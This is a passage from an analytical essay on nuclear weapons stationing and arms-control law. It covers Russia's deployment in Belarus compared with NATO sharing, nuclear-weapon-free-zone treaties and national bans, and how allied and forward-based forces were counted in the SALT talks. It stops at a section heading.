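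The most likely storage site for Russian warheads in Belarus is a Cold War depot near Asipovichy. In mid-2023, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Russian Nuclear Weapons Deployment Plans in Belarus* that they were "underwhelmed" by the visual evidence. The site has changed a great deal since. Kristensen and colleagues list four layers of perimeter fencing, a new guarded entrance, air-defence mounds, and a rail line into the depot. New housing nearby could serve the 12th GUMO, the Russian defence ministry directorate responsible for nuclear warheads. The broadcaster RFE/RL found a more telling detail in the railway documents, which mention a store of chemicals for iodine treatment, a precaution against radioactive releases. Belarusian law requires such stores only within 100 kilometres of a nuclear power station or the Chernobyl exclusion zone, and the base is not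 near either.

All this shows that someone is preparing a nuclear store, but it doesn't show that the store holds warheads. Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence that any had arrived. They think warheads would most likely come by rail, but the rail line and loading platform were still unfinished in March 2026, more than two years after Lukashenko declared the deliveries complete. In Pozirk's *UN researcher doubts presence of Russian nukes in Belarus*, Pavel Podvig of the UN's disarmament research institute says that Belarus most likely has no warheads, given how Russia handles them.

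Western officials told *Foreign Policy* magazine in March 2024 that the deployment was real, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* notes that they may have meant only the launchers. The Al Jazeera article says that Russia supplied nuclear weapons for the May 2026 drills but gives no independent evidence. The US Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports only that Putin has said the deployment took place.

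A few dozen warheads could have crossed the border unseen, so Podvig may be too confident. But Kristensen and colleagues expect the Su-25s to collect their bombs in Russia on the way to their targets, which would let Belarus take part in nuclear sharing without storing any bombs on its territory in peacetime.

### The comparison with NATO

| | NATO | Russia and Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | United States | Russia |
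| Peacetime custody | US forces, at bases in five host countries | Russia's 12th GUMO, in Belarus or in Russia |
| Who would fly or fire | Host-country pilots, in their own aircraft | Belarusian pilots and Iskander crews; Russian crews for the Oreshnik, it appears |
| Consultation | Nuclear Planning Group | Joint exercises and talks between the presidents; no known equivalent body |
| Who decides on use | US president | Russian president, with a second Russian signature |
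| Host's say | Can refuse a launch from its territory | Lukashenko claims a veto |

The arrangement for the Su-25s and the Iskanders closely resembles NATO nuclear sharing. In Lewis's account of a nuclear Iskander strike, the launch unit would drive to a meeting point in the field, where a 12th GUMO convoy would bring the warheads. The warheads would go onto the missiles, and the armed missiles onto the launch vehicles. If the crew were Belarusian, a non-nuclear state would receive a nuclear weapon at that meeting, as Belgium would when an American officer released a B61 to a Belgian pilot.

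In 1967 the United States, to protect NATO, interpreted the NPT as covering warheads but not the vehicles that carry them. The same interpretation allowed Russia to give Belarus the launchers beforehand.

The Oreshnik fits the comparison less well. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of Russia's 101st Missile Brigade were in Belarus with the missile (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus*). If Russian soldiers guard the missile and would also fire it, Russia is stationing the weapon in Belarus without sharing it. No Belarusian would then receive a warhead, so Russia has an easier legal case for the Oreshnik, its most powerful weapon in Belarus, than for ten old attack aircraft.

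The biggest difference is consultation. NATO's host countries consult through the Nuclear Planning Group, while Belarus deals alone with a much larger neighbour on which it depends for cheap energy. Belarus therefore probably has less influence over Russian plans than Germany has over American ones. If influence counted as "control", the Belarus arrangement would be the more lawful of the two.

### Lukashenko's veto

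Lukashenko describes his role in grander terms. Colangelo quotes him as claiming a personal "veto" over the use of the weapons, and also as saying, "These are our weapons and we will use them." NATO's host countries have such a veto, but a power to use the weapons would make Belarus a nuclear state by President Johnson's test of 1966 and put both Russia and Belarus in breach of the NPT.

Colangelo treats the second claim as a plan that Belarus has announced, and concludes that carrying it out would violate the treaty. The conclusion is right, but there is little sign of such a plan beyond Lukashenko's rhetoric. Russia told the UN in October 2023 that the weapons were "fully under the control of the Russian Federation". Kristensen and colleagues report that only three Russians, Putin, his defence minister and his chief of the general staff, are believed to hold the briefcases that can authorise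 a nuclear launch. One of the other two must countersign Putin's order.

The veto is more plausible, if only because Belarusian pilots could refuse to take off. No one knows whether it would hold in a crisis, with so many Russian troops in the country.

### Russia's reversal

At the 2015 Review Conference, Russia said that NATO's training and planning violated Articles I and II of the NPT. A 2019 Russian paper said that the practice contradicted "the spirit and letter" of the treaty. In 2023, Russian instructors were giving Belarusians the same kind of training. "We are actually doing everything they have been doing for decades," Putin said that March, and he insisted that Russia was breaking no obligation. Belarus has also reversed its position, having called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central and Eastern Europe in the late 1990s.

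Hood observes that neither government has published a long legal defence and that both rely on the comparison with NATO. In June 2023, Russia's foreign ministry also argued that its case was better than NATO's because Russia and Belarus form a Union State with a single territory and a common military doctrine. The Union State is a loose association that the two countries have been building since the 1990s. If it were one country, the weapons would not have gone abroad and neither government would need the NATO precedent. But Belarus is a separate party to the NPT, and Lukashenko has spent years resisting a merger. The Union State also falls short of the federation described in the American answers of 1967, because it doesn't run its own defence and foreign policy.

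China has taken over the campaign that Russia dropped. In July 2024, two Chinese institutes presented a report that called NATO's training of allied crews a "special form" of proliferation. Alberque (2025) replies in *China's Underwhelming Effort to Undermine NATO's Nuclear Deterrent* that by that standard Russia is guilty too, since it has trained Belarusian pilots and missile crews. The objection is fair, but it helps NATO only if NATO accepts that Russia's training is lawful.

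### What NATO governments can object to

At the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2023, several delegations said that Russia's nuclear activities violated the NPT. Belarus replied that its cooperation with Russia was nothing new, since NATO had long done the same. Delegations that defend NATO's arrangements have trouble answering this, because the premises of NATO's legal defence all cover Belarus too. Colangelo accepts that they do and concludes that if one arrangement is legal, so is the other. Hood's doubts apply equally to both.

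According to Alberque, who defends NATO, the United States doesn't claim an exemption for old arrangements and bases its case on the treaty's wording. That wording means the same for Russia, which helped to choose it. The US case therefore gives a NATO government no basis for treating its arrangements differently because they are older than the treaty and everyone knew about them, while Russia's date from 2023. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons in East Germany from 1958 and later in four other allied countries, partly under arrangements like NATO's.

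That leaves control as the only treaty objection that a defender of NATO sharing can make consistently. American diplomats raised it in the same debate, saying that the United States keeps custody and control of its bombs and expressing concern about Lukashenko's claim to control Russia's. If he could fire the weapons, Belarus would be in breach and NATO's hosts would not. On the available evidence he can't, so the objection fails on the facts.

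Political objections do not need to be consistent in this way. A government can call a deployment lawful but reckless, and it has ample grounds to criticize this one, which Russia announced in the second year of its war against Ukraine, in a country it had used to launch the invasion. Ukraine's recent complaints are mostly political. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned in May 2026 that Russia was drawing Belarus into new aggression and that the drills might prepare an attack on Kyiv, though a Ukrainian analyst thought the Russian forces there were too small for one. According to *Лукашенко допустил вывод российских ракет с ядерным зарядом из Беларуси* (2026), an article on the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, Zelenskyy has also said that NATO should treat the Oreshnik in Belarus as a legitimate target. Countries that reject all nuclear sharing have the easiest position to defend, because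 they can cite the treaty against both sides.

### Why the deployment changed no account

No treaty limited the number of these weapons, in Belarus or anywhere else:

- **Tactical warheads and bombs.** New START covered only strategic weapons, and it expired in February 2026. The NPT sets no numbers.
- **The Iskander.** Its range of up to 500 kilometres kept it below the range that the INF treaty banned.
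- **The Oreshnik.** Lewis puts its range at about 3,500 kilometres, too short for New START. The INF treaty would have banned it outright, but that treaty ended in 2019.
- **The Su-25s.** The CFE treaty counted combat aircraft, whatever they carried. These were already Belarusian, so new bomb racks made no difference.

A ceiling on non-strategic warheads would have forced the parties to choose a counting rule. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with low confidence, that Russia has about 1,794 of these warheads. Suppose Russia moved 50 of them to the depot at Asipovichy. An owner rule would still count all 1,794 as Russia's. So would a control rule, as long as Lukashenko can't fire them. A host rule would count 1,744 as Russia's and 50 as Belarus's, so Russia could build 50 more without exceeding its old total. A host rule would also require inspectors to know what is in the depot, and outsiders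 can't currently say whether it holds 50 warheads or none.

The same uncertainty would make a withdrawal harder to verify. On 18 November 2026 the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the weapons a "forced measure" against European militarisation (Mironov, 2026, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*). A week later a French journalist asked Lukashenko whether Russia might remove its nuclear-capable missiles if the West agreed not to move its own missiles or nuclear weapons closer to Russia. He answered, "Anything is possible during negotiations", according to the Belarusian state outlet SB News (*Lukashenko on possible compromises during talks*). The decision would be Putin's. Satellites could probably confirm that the Oreshnik launchers had left Krichev, but an empty depot at Asipovichy would look much the same whether Russia had removed its warheads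 or never sent any.

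## Host countries that forbid stationing: nuclear-weapon-free zones

The NPT allows a country to host an ally's nuclear weapons, so a country that wants none on its soil has to ban them itself. About a hundred countries have done this by joining treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones. The treaties use a host rule with a limit of zero, so each party must keep all nuclear weapons off its territory, whoever owns or controls them.

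A limit of zero removes some problems of attribution. It doesn't matter whether a bomb counts as American or German if both are forbidden, and an owner can't escape the rule by transferring the bomb to the host. But it becomes harder for negotiators to decide whether a bomb on a visiting ship counts, and for the host to find out whether one is aboard.

Latin American governments began work on the first of these treaties in 1963, a few months after the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. The Soviet Union had owned and guarded those missiles, but in a war American aircraft would still have bombed Cuba. The preamble to the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) justifies the ban partly on the grounds that nuclear weapons in any Latin American country would make it a target and start an arms race in the region.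 A government worried about this cares more about where the weapons are than about who owns them.

### What the five treaties forbid

Four more regions followed Latin America in creating nuclear-weapon-free zones. The Centre for International Law in Singapore publishes their treaties, including the *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, the *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* and the *2006 Treaty on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Central Asia*.

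| Treaty | What the host must keep out | Moving weapons by land | Foreign ships and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco, 1967 (Latin America) | Receipt, storage, installation, deployment, any possession | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Rarotonga, 1985 (South Pacific) | Stationing | Counts as stationing | Host decides on visits and transit |
| Bangkok, 1995 (Southeast Asia) | Stationing | Outside the definition of stationing | Host decides, "on being notified" |
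| Pelindaba, 1996 (Africa) | Stationing | Counts as stationing | Host decides on visits and transit |
| Semipalatinsk, 2006 (Central Asia) | Stationing, storage, receipt, any possession or control | Host decides on transit | Host decides on visits and transit |

All five treaties prohibit storage, installation and deployment, so an American vault like the one at Büchel would be illegal anywhere in these regions. The treaties differ mainly over transport. The African treaty copies the South Pacific rule on transport by land. The Bangkok treaty forbids its members, which have no nuclear weapons, to transport them "by any means", but only forbids them to let other states *station* weapons. The Central Asian treaty drops transport from the definition of stationing and lets each party decide about transit by land, air and water. Kazakhstan could therefore allow a Russian train carrying warheads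 to cross its territory, but not to unload them into a depot.

None of the five treaties covers an aircraft or missile that can be separated from the warhead it carries. A foreign air force could permanently base nuclear-capable bombers in a zone if it kept the bombs outside it.

The treaties also use different verbs, requiring South Pacific governments to "prevent" stationing, African governments to "prohibit" it, and Latin American governments to do both. If a foreign air force secretly left a nuclear bomb at an airfield, a South Pacific government would arguably be in breach for failing to prevent it, while an African government that had outlawed stationing might not be.

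The bans in these treaties cover less area than maps of the zones suggest. The Rarotonga treaty's zone includes a vast area of ocean, but its ban applies only to the parties' territory, including their territorial seas. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles can therefore patrol the open ocean inside the zone without violating the treaty.

All five treaties also forbid the parties to possess or control nuclear weapons. In the later four, the ban on control applies even outside the zone, so a party may not acquire bombs and keep them in an ally's bunker, where a host rule alone would not cover them.

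### Why transit stayed with the host

Transit was already contentious in the 1960s. According to the Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, the Latin American negotiators disagreed over transit guarantees, and the obligations they adopted don't mention transit. The United States later declared that each party remained free to grant or deny it, while the Soviet Union declared that allowing it would defeat the treaty's purpose.

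The later treaties include the American reading in their text, for practical reasons. A regional treaty can't take away rights that other countries have under the law of the sea, including innocent passage, the right of ships to sail through a country's territorial sea if they don't threaten it. The South Pacific, Southeast Asian and African treaties all preserve those rights, so the host's discretion covers only port calls, flights and other movements that need its permission anyway. A stricter ban would also have split the members, because only some were allied with a nuclear power.

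None of the nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties limits the length of a visit. Going by the text alone, a ship with nuclear weapons could stay in port for six months and still count as visiting. The CFE treaty, by contrast, exempts tanks in transit for only seven days.

### The prohibition treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN opened for signature in 2017, applies the same host rule without a regional boundary. Each party promises not to allow any stationing, installation or deployment of nuclear weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This clause covers the gap that critics found in the NPT. Hayashi (2021), in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited*, finds it uncontroversial that a NATO country with American nuclear bombs on its soil could not comply.

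The treaty also requires each new party to declare whether another state has nuclear weapons on its territory. If Belgium joined, it would have to disclose whether there are any at Kleine Brogel. A party hosting such weapons must have them removed within 90 days, a deadline set by the members. But the treaty doesn't explicitly ban transit, so port calls raise much the same questions as in the regional zones.

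Hayashi argues that a country relying on an ally's nuclear weapons would breach other parts of the treaty even if it hosted none. That makes the treaty much harder for NATO members to join than a ban on stationing alone would be. No country that has nuclear weapons or hosts American bombs has joined, so the treaty has not yet led to the removal of any stationed weapons.

### How the rule reaches owners

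A zone treaty binds only the countries in the zone. If the United States stored nuclear bombs in Fiji, only Fiji would be in breach, unless the United States had accepted a separate obligation. Negotiators therefore attach protocols for the five nuclear-weapon states to sign.

In most of the protocols, nuclear-weapon states mainly promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members, in exchange for the members' ban. That promise doesn't cover where weapons may be kept, but other clauses do. Under the Central Asian protocol, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to "contribute to any act that constitutes a violation" of the treaty, so Russia would break its own promise by storing warheads in Kazakhstan. The Pacific Islands Forum's *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty Protocol 1* (2024) requires outside powers to apply the stationing ban in their own territories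 inside the zone, which for France include French Polynesia.

All five nuclear-weapon states have ratified the Latin American protocol in which they promise not to use nuclear weapons. Britain, China, France and Russia have also ratified the equivalent protocols for the South Pacific and Africa. The United States has signed those protocols, but the Senate has not approved them. All five signed the Central Asian protocol on the same day, according to the Centre for International Law's *2014 Protocol to the Treaty on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Central Asia* (2014), and all but the United States had ratified it by May 2016, according to the encyclopaedia article *Central Asian Nuclear Weapon Free Zone*. None of the five had signed the Southeast Asian protocol by the end of 2025. One reason is that the Southeast Asian zone includes exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles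 from the coast, and owners accept a host's rule more readily when it does not restrict their navies.

The Central Asian treaty drew a different objection. Article 12 preserves the parties' rights and obligations under earlier treaties, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have a 1992 defence pact with Russia. World Politics Review's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* reports that Britain, France and the United States worried about loopholes, and SLDinfo's *The Central Asian Nuclear Free Zone Agreement* (2012) discusses whether Russia could deploy weapons in the zone or move them through it. Transit is clearly possible with the host's consent. Deployment is much harder to defend, because Article 12 also requires the parties to carry out the treaty's purposes effectively, and a Russian depot would defeat the purpose of the zone.

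### Neither confirm nor deny

Owners generally refuse to say whether a particular site or ship has nuclear weapons. *NATO and the Frameworks of Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament* (Caughley and Afina, 2020) notes that NATO neither confirms nor denies the number or exact location of the American bombs in Europe, although the host countries are widely known.

Owners have several reasons not to disclose where their weapons are. An enemy that doesn't know the locations has to plan against more targets, and thieves and saboteurs have less information. Allied governments can also avoid an argument at home over every port call. The Finnish government's bill to loosen the country's nuclear ban, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagar om ändring av kärnenergilagen* (2026), treats deliberate vagueness as part of nuclear deterrence.

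The policy also has to cover ships that carry no nuclear weapons. Suppose ten of a navy's 100 ships carry them. If its officers truthfully deny having nuclear weapons on 90 ships, their silence about the other ten reveals which ships carry them. The navy can keep its secret only by refusing to answer for all 100. A host that receives one of these ships at random has a 10 per cent chance of hosting a nuclear weapon and learns nothing more by asking.

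A host country cannot verify its own ban. Under the law of the sea, foreign warships are immune from inspection in port. Radiation detectors on the quay would not help much either. Finland's nuclear safety authority, quoted in the Finnish bill, says that radiation is only slightly raised very close to a nuclear weapon, where outsiders have no access.

The inspection systems in the zone treaties are mostly designed for problems other than stationing. NTI's *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone (SPNFZ) Treaty of Rarotonga* lists reports, exchanges of information and safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The treaty also has a complaints procedure that can lead to special inspections, and Southeast Asian governments can request a fact-finding mission. The original Latin American text went furthest, providing for checks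 on weapons "introduced from abroad" and full and free access for inspectors, though the parties later amended the article on special inspections, as OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002) records. Inspectors with such powers could probably find bombs stored in a bunker, but a foreign captain could still refuse to let them board a ship.

A host's public policy can differ from what is stationed on its territory, as it did in Denmark. Danish policy was to accept no nuclear weapons in peacetime, but in 1957 the prime minister privately indicated to the United States that he would not object to weapons in Greenland, then a Danish province. The United States stored some there from 1958 to 1965. The Danish public learned of the prime minister's assent only in 1995.

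### New Zealand and the USS *Buchanan*

In early 1985 the United States asked New Zealand, its ally under the ANZUS pact, to let the USS *Buchanan* visit. The destroyer ran on conventional fuel but could carry nuclear depth charges. Prime Minister David Lange's government had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports, and American officials would not say whether the ship carried any. New Zealand refused in February. The United States cut military cooperation and, in 1986, suspended its security commitment to New Zealand.

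No treaty required New Zealand to refuse the visit. It signed the Rarotonga treaty only that August, and the treaty lets each member decide whether to allow port visits. Australia joined the same treaty and continued to receive American ships without asking whether they carried nuclear weapons.

New Zealand then found a way to enforce its ban without requiring a visiting navy to confirm or deny that its ship carried nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 law, the prime minister may approve a foreign warship's visit only if satisfied that it will carry no nuclear weapons, and judges this from other evidence. This worked better after 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. By 2016, under the same law, New Zealand knew enough about American practice to approve a visit by the destroyer USS *Sampson* without an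 answer about that particular ship. It was the first visit by an American warship in more than thirty years.

### Diego Garcia

Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a large American base, belongs to the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain separated from Mauritius in 1965 and which Mauritius claims. The Pelindaba treaty's zone includes all islands that the Organization of African Unity considered part of Africa in its resolutions, so African governments could include Diego Garcia without British consent. Their map of the zone shows the archipelago with a note that leaves sovereignty open. UNIDIR's *The Treaty of Pelindaba on the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (2023) includes a tentative list from the negotiations, covering islands around Africa and territories under non-African powers.

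Britain ratified the African zone's protocols for nuclear-weapon states but did not accept that they covered the Chagos Archipelago. Russia said its own promises would not apply there while a nuclear power had a base on the islands. So for decades Britain governed Diego Garcia without accepting that the ban applied there, although Mauritius, which claimed the island, had accepted the ban.

On 22 May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would recognise Mauritian sovereignty over the Chagos Archipelago and let Britain run Diego Garcia for 99 years, so that the base could continue operating. Britain had not yet passed the legislation it needed to ratify the treaty when President Donald Trump attacked it in January 2026.

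If the transfer takes effect, the gap in the zone should close. The treaty requires Mauritius to prohibit stationing "in its territory", makes no exception for bases under foreign administration, and allows no reservations. An American store of nuclear bombs on the island would therefore put Mauritius in breach, even though Britain would run the island and the United States would run the base. The visit clause would still allow Mauritius to accept visits by nuclear-armed submarines and aircraft. Even without the treaty, hosting nuclear weapons would be awkward for Mauritius, which criticised the NPT in 1968 for failing to deal with stationing.

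### American bombers in Australia

The US Air Force regularly sends B-52 bombers to northern Australia, and the two governments have planned space for six at a time at the Tindal air base. Some B-52s can carry nuclear weapons. Under the Rarotonga treaty, Australia can host the bombers for as long as it likes, because the treaty's definition of a nuclear device excludes aircraft that can be separated from the device. Hosting them raises a problem under the treaty only if they bring nuclear weapons.

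Foreign Minister Penny Wong told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Australia respected the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. She also said that the treaty did not prevent visits by foreign aircraft, which is correct for a single visit. But unloading a nuclear weapon and putting it in a bunker would be storage, which the treaty bans.

Rotation is harder to classify. Suppose six bombers carrying nuclear weapons came to Tindal for 60 days, six more replaced them on the day they left, and this continued all year. Each aircraft would only be visiting, but the base would always have six armed bombers. That looks like deployment, which the treaty includes in its definition of stationing. It is better to count the rotation as stationing, since otherwise an owner could keep a permanent nuclear force in the zone by changing the aircraft every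 two months.

The United States probably doesn't bring nuclear weapons to Tindal in peacetime. It has little reason to, and it ended routine flights by nuclear-armed bombers in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland. But Australians have to rely on American practice and restraint, because their government doesn't ask what visiting bombers are carrying.

### Finland's repeal of its ban

A country can also set its own limit of zero without joining a zone, as Finland did by law in 1987. On 5 March 2026, the government published a proposal to relax the ban (Arms Control Association). Parliament approved it by 125 votes to 61 on 17 June (Euronews 2026), and President Alexander Stubb signed it on 26 June (Johnson, *American University International Law Review*). It was due to take effect on 1 July (Thanh Hà, *Finland officially allows the deployment of nuclear weapons*).

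The new law allows people to bring nuclear weapons into Finland, or to transport, supply or possess them there, as part of NATO's collective defence or of defence cooperation. The government's bill says this cooperation can be bilateral or multilateral, so the exception could apparently cover French weapons as well as American ones. Acquiring, developing, making or detonating a nuclear weapon in Finland remains a crime in all circumstances. Finland has in effect replaced a host rule with something close to the NPT's control rule.

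The government considered keeping the ban in peacetime and lifting it in wartime. It rejected this because deterrence has to work all the time, and because others could misread a change of law during a crisis.

The bill also compares Finland with its neighbours. Norway and Denmark keep nuclear weapons out by policy, and both affirmed those policies in their defence agreements with the United States. Sweden says it sees no need for nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime. None of the three has a law like the one Finland repealed. Lithuania has a stronger barrier in its constitution, which bans weapons of mass destruction and foreign bases. That ban could soon matter, since the United States might consider placing nuclear weapons in Poland or the Baltic states, according to a June 2026 news report that Johnson cites.

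Finland needed less than four months to go from a published draft to a new law, and Belarus removed its nuclear-free pledge with one referendum. Leaving a nuclear-weapon-free zone takes longer. Governments in the African, Central Asian and South Pacific zones must give twelve months' notice. African and Central Asian governments must also explain which extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, while a South Pacific government may leave only if another party has committed a serious violation.

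## Forward-based and third-country forces in the SALT and INF talks

From 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They applied an owner rule to the weapons they agreed to count, with little discussion. An American missile submarine counted as American whether it docked in South Carolina or in Scotland. The two sides argued for years about other weapons near the Soviet Union, which they left out of the count.

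Forward-based systems were US aircraft and missiles in Europe and Asia, or on ships nearby, that could hit the Soviet Union only because they were so close to it. Third-country forces were the nuclear weapons of Britain and France. Negotiators disagreed about whether the American aircraft should count at all. Their dispute over British and French submarines was about attribution, meaning whose limit the weapons should count toward. Soviet negotiators wanted either to count them against the US limit or to be allowed extra weapons of their own as compensation.

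### Two definitions of a strategic weapon

Soviet negotiators wanted to count as "strategic" any American or Soviet weapon that could reach the other side's territory. *SALT 1*, an official US history republished by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that this would have included shorter-range American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers. It would have left out Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. American negotiators proposed to count only intercontinental weapons. They argued that their forward-based aircraft were there to offset the Soviet missiles and bombers that threatened US allies, and that bargaining them away would undermine promises to those allies. The two sides began exploring possible packages in the spring of 1970 and, according to NTI, reached an impasse over this question.

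The Soviet argument had force. A nuclear bomb does the same damage to Leningrad whether the aircraft carrying it took off from Nebraska or eastern England, and the aircraft from England arrives sooner. The United States had reasoned in much the same way in 1962, when it risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba that had a range of about 2,000 kilometres and would not have counted as strategic under the definition American negotiators defended in SALT.

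But the Soviet definition was lopsided. Suppose each superpower has 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The United States also has 300 shorter-range aircraft in Europe, and the Soviet Union has 600 shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. The Soviet definition gives 1,300 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union, while the American one gives 1,000 each. Counting every weapon that could hit either party *or its allies* would give 1,300 and 1,600, so which side is ahead depends only on the definition.

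It would also have been hard to apply. An attack aircraft in Virginia could not reach the Soviet Union and so would not have counted, but the same aircraft on a carrier in the eastern Mediterranean would have. The American total would have changed as carriers moved. Many of these aircraft could also carry conventional bombs, and the parties relied on satellites for verification, which can't show what an aircraft will carry in a war.

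Once it suited them, both governments made roughly the arguments they had earlier rejected about American aircraft. In the mid-1970s American negotiators wanted to count a new Soviet bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, because it might be able to reach the United States. Soviet negotiators replied that it was a medium-range aircraft meant for other targets.

The agreements used the American definition. In 1972 the parties agreed that an intercontinental missile was one whose range exceeded the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. SALT II later set this threshold at 5,500 kilometres. Because the threshold was based on the distance between the two homelands, a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres did not count as intercontinental, even if it was based in West Germany and aimed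 at Minsk.

### The 1972 statement on allied submarines

The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons was a five-year freeze. Its protocol, printed in FAS's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), allowed the United States up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. A history by the U.S. Department of Defense puts the limits on land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

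These maximums cannot be added together, because a side could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers (656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union) only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The combined totals were therefore about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of nearly 650.

On 17 May, nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov made a unilateral statement arguing that his side should be allowed more submarines. He said the Soviet Union agreed that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with up to 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies went beyond the submarines they already had in service or under construction, he said,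 the Soviet Union would have the right to "a corresponding increase" in its own.

Semenov was trying to count three countries' submarines under a single limit. That limit conflicted with the protocol, which allowed the United States to build up to 44 submarines. If it had built all 44, the nine allied submarines would have brought NATO's total to 53 submarines and 854 launchers, more than Semenov's statement allowed, even if the allies had built no more.

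Semenov also complained about American submarine bases abroad, at Holy Loch in Scotland, Rota in Spain and on the Pacific island of Guam. The submarines there already counted as American, so his complaint was about the advantage of having the bases. If a submarine can stay at sea for 60 days and needs three days to travel each way, it spends 54 days in its patrol area. If it needs 12 days each way, it spends only 36. In this example, a navy without foreign bases would need 50 percent more submarines to keep the same number on patrol. A rule that only counts how many submarines each country owns does not account for this difference.

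The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied on 24 May that the United States did "not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement". Semenov repeated the statement on 26 May, the day of the signing, and Smith rejected it again. Smith's replies prevented the kind of argument that followed Roshchin's silence about the NPT in 1967. The Soviet Union could still claim a right to more submarines, but it could not say that the United States had agreed.

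The omitted forces probably explain part of the gap between the American and Soviet limits, though it is hard to be sure. Semenov himself said that the deal "only partially compensates" for the imbalance. The agreement also left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had roughly 300 more. Subtracting those 300 and the 144 allied missiles from the Soviet lead leaves about 200 launchers, compared with several hundred American forward-based aircraft. By this rough arithmetic, the Soviet case for compensation was not absurd. But no one negotiated the limits this way, and American officials had other reasons to accept them. The Soviet Union was building missiles much faster, and the United States was ahead in MIRVs, missiles whose several warheads can each hit a different target.

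The US Congress disliked the gap, whatever the reason for it. When it approved the agreement in September 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. After that, Soviet negotiators had little chance of winning a higher limit as compensation.

### The price of equality at Vladivostok

They tried anyway, and the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79*, a State Department history written in 1985, traces the proposals from one meeting to the next in the autumn of 1974. The numbers are combined totals for intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers.

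| Offer | US limit | Soviet limit | Omitted forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 9 October | 2,200 by the end of 1983 | 2,200 by the end of 1983 | No compensation |
| Leonid Brezhnev, 25 October | 2,000 | 2,400 | Soviet side demands compensation for forward-based, British and French weapons |
| Brezhnev, 26 October | 2,200 | 2,400 | US figure covers US launchers only |
| US counterproposal, 13 November | 2,200 through 1983, then 2,400 | 2,400 | No compensation |
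| Vladivostok, 23–24 November | 2,400 | 2,400 | Left out; US offers to leave Rota |

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Brezhnev in October that a single submarine of the new American Trident class would carry twice as many warheads as Britain and France had together. He meant that the allied forces were too small to matter, though the same comparison could suggest that counting them might have put the United States at little disadvantage.

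President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 November. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the Soviet side was still raising the issue. Brezhnev complained that Americans described France as outside NATO, "but it is us and not you whom French missiles can reach". When Ford said that Congress and the public would reject unequal numbers, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko answered that Soviet citizens would also have questions about American bases in Europe, the British and French weapons, and the US fleet in the Mediterranean.

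Ford then offered to stop using the Rota base for missile submarines from 1984. Later in the session, Brezhnev proposed equal limits of 2,400 launchers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. On the second day, according to the next U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger promised a letter from the president about Rota when the two countries signed the treaty. They did not sign in 1975 as planned, and Spain secured the submarines' departure itself through a 1976 treaty with the United States that required them to leave by July 1979.

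The 1985 study counts the equal limits as a major Soviet concession, and on paper they were, since the Soviet Union got no extra launchers for the forward-based systems or for the allies. But it also gained from the deal. The equal limit of 2,400 launchers was 200 higher than the United States had proposed in October, and close to what the Soviet Union already had. Kissinger told Brezhnev that the last 200 American launchers "would not be very good systems", because the United States could reach 2,400 only by keeping old bombers and submarines. He said that on strategic grounds he would have preferred an unequal deal, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more MIRVs for the United States, but that it was politically impossible. The Soviet Union also kept its very large land-based missiles with no limit on how many could carry MIRVs, although Ford had asked for a limit of 200.

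In the record, neither leader describes these terms as given in exchange for leaving out those forces. But the Soviet side used the omitted forces to argue for better terms throughout, and it accepted equal numbers only when the other terms suited it. The ceiling of 2,400 is therefore less neutral than it looks. A state that loses an argument about what to count can ask for a higher ceiling or fewer restrictions under it.

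### Article XII and what Washington told its allies

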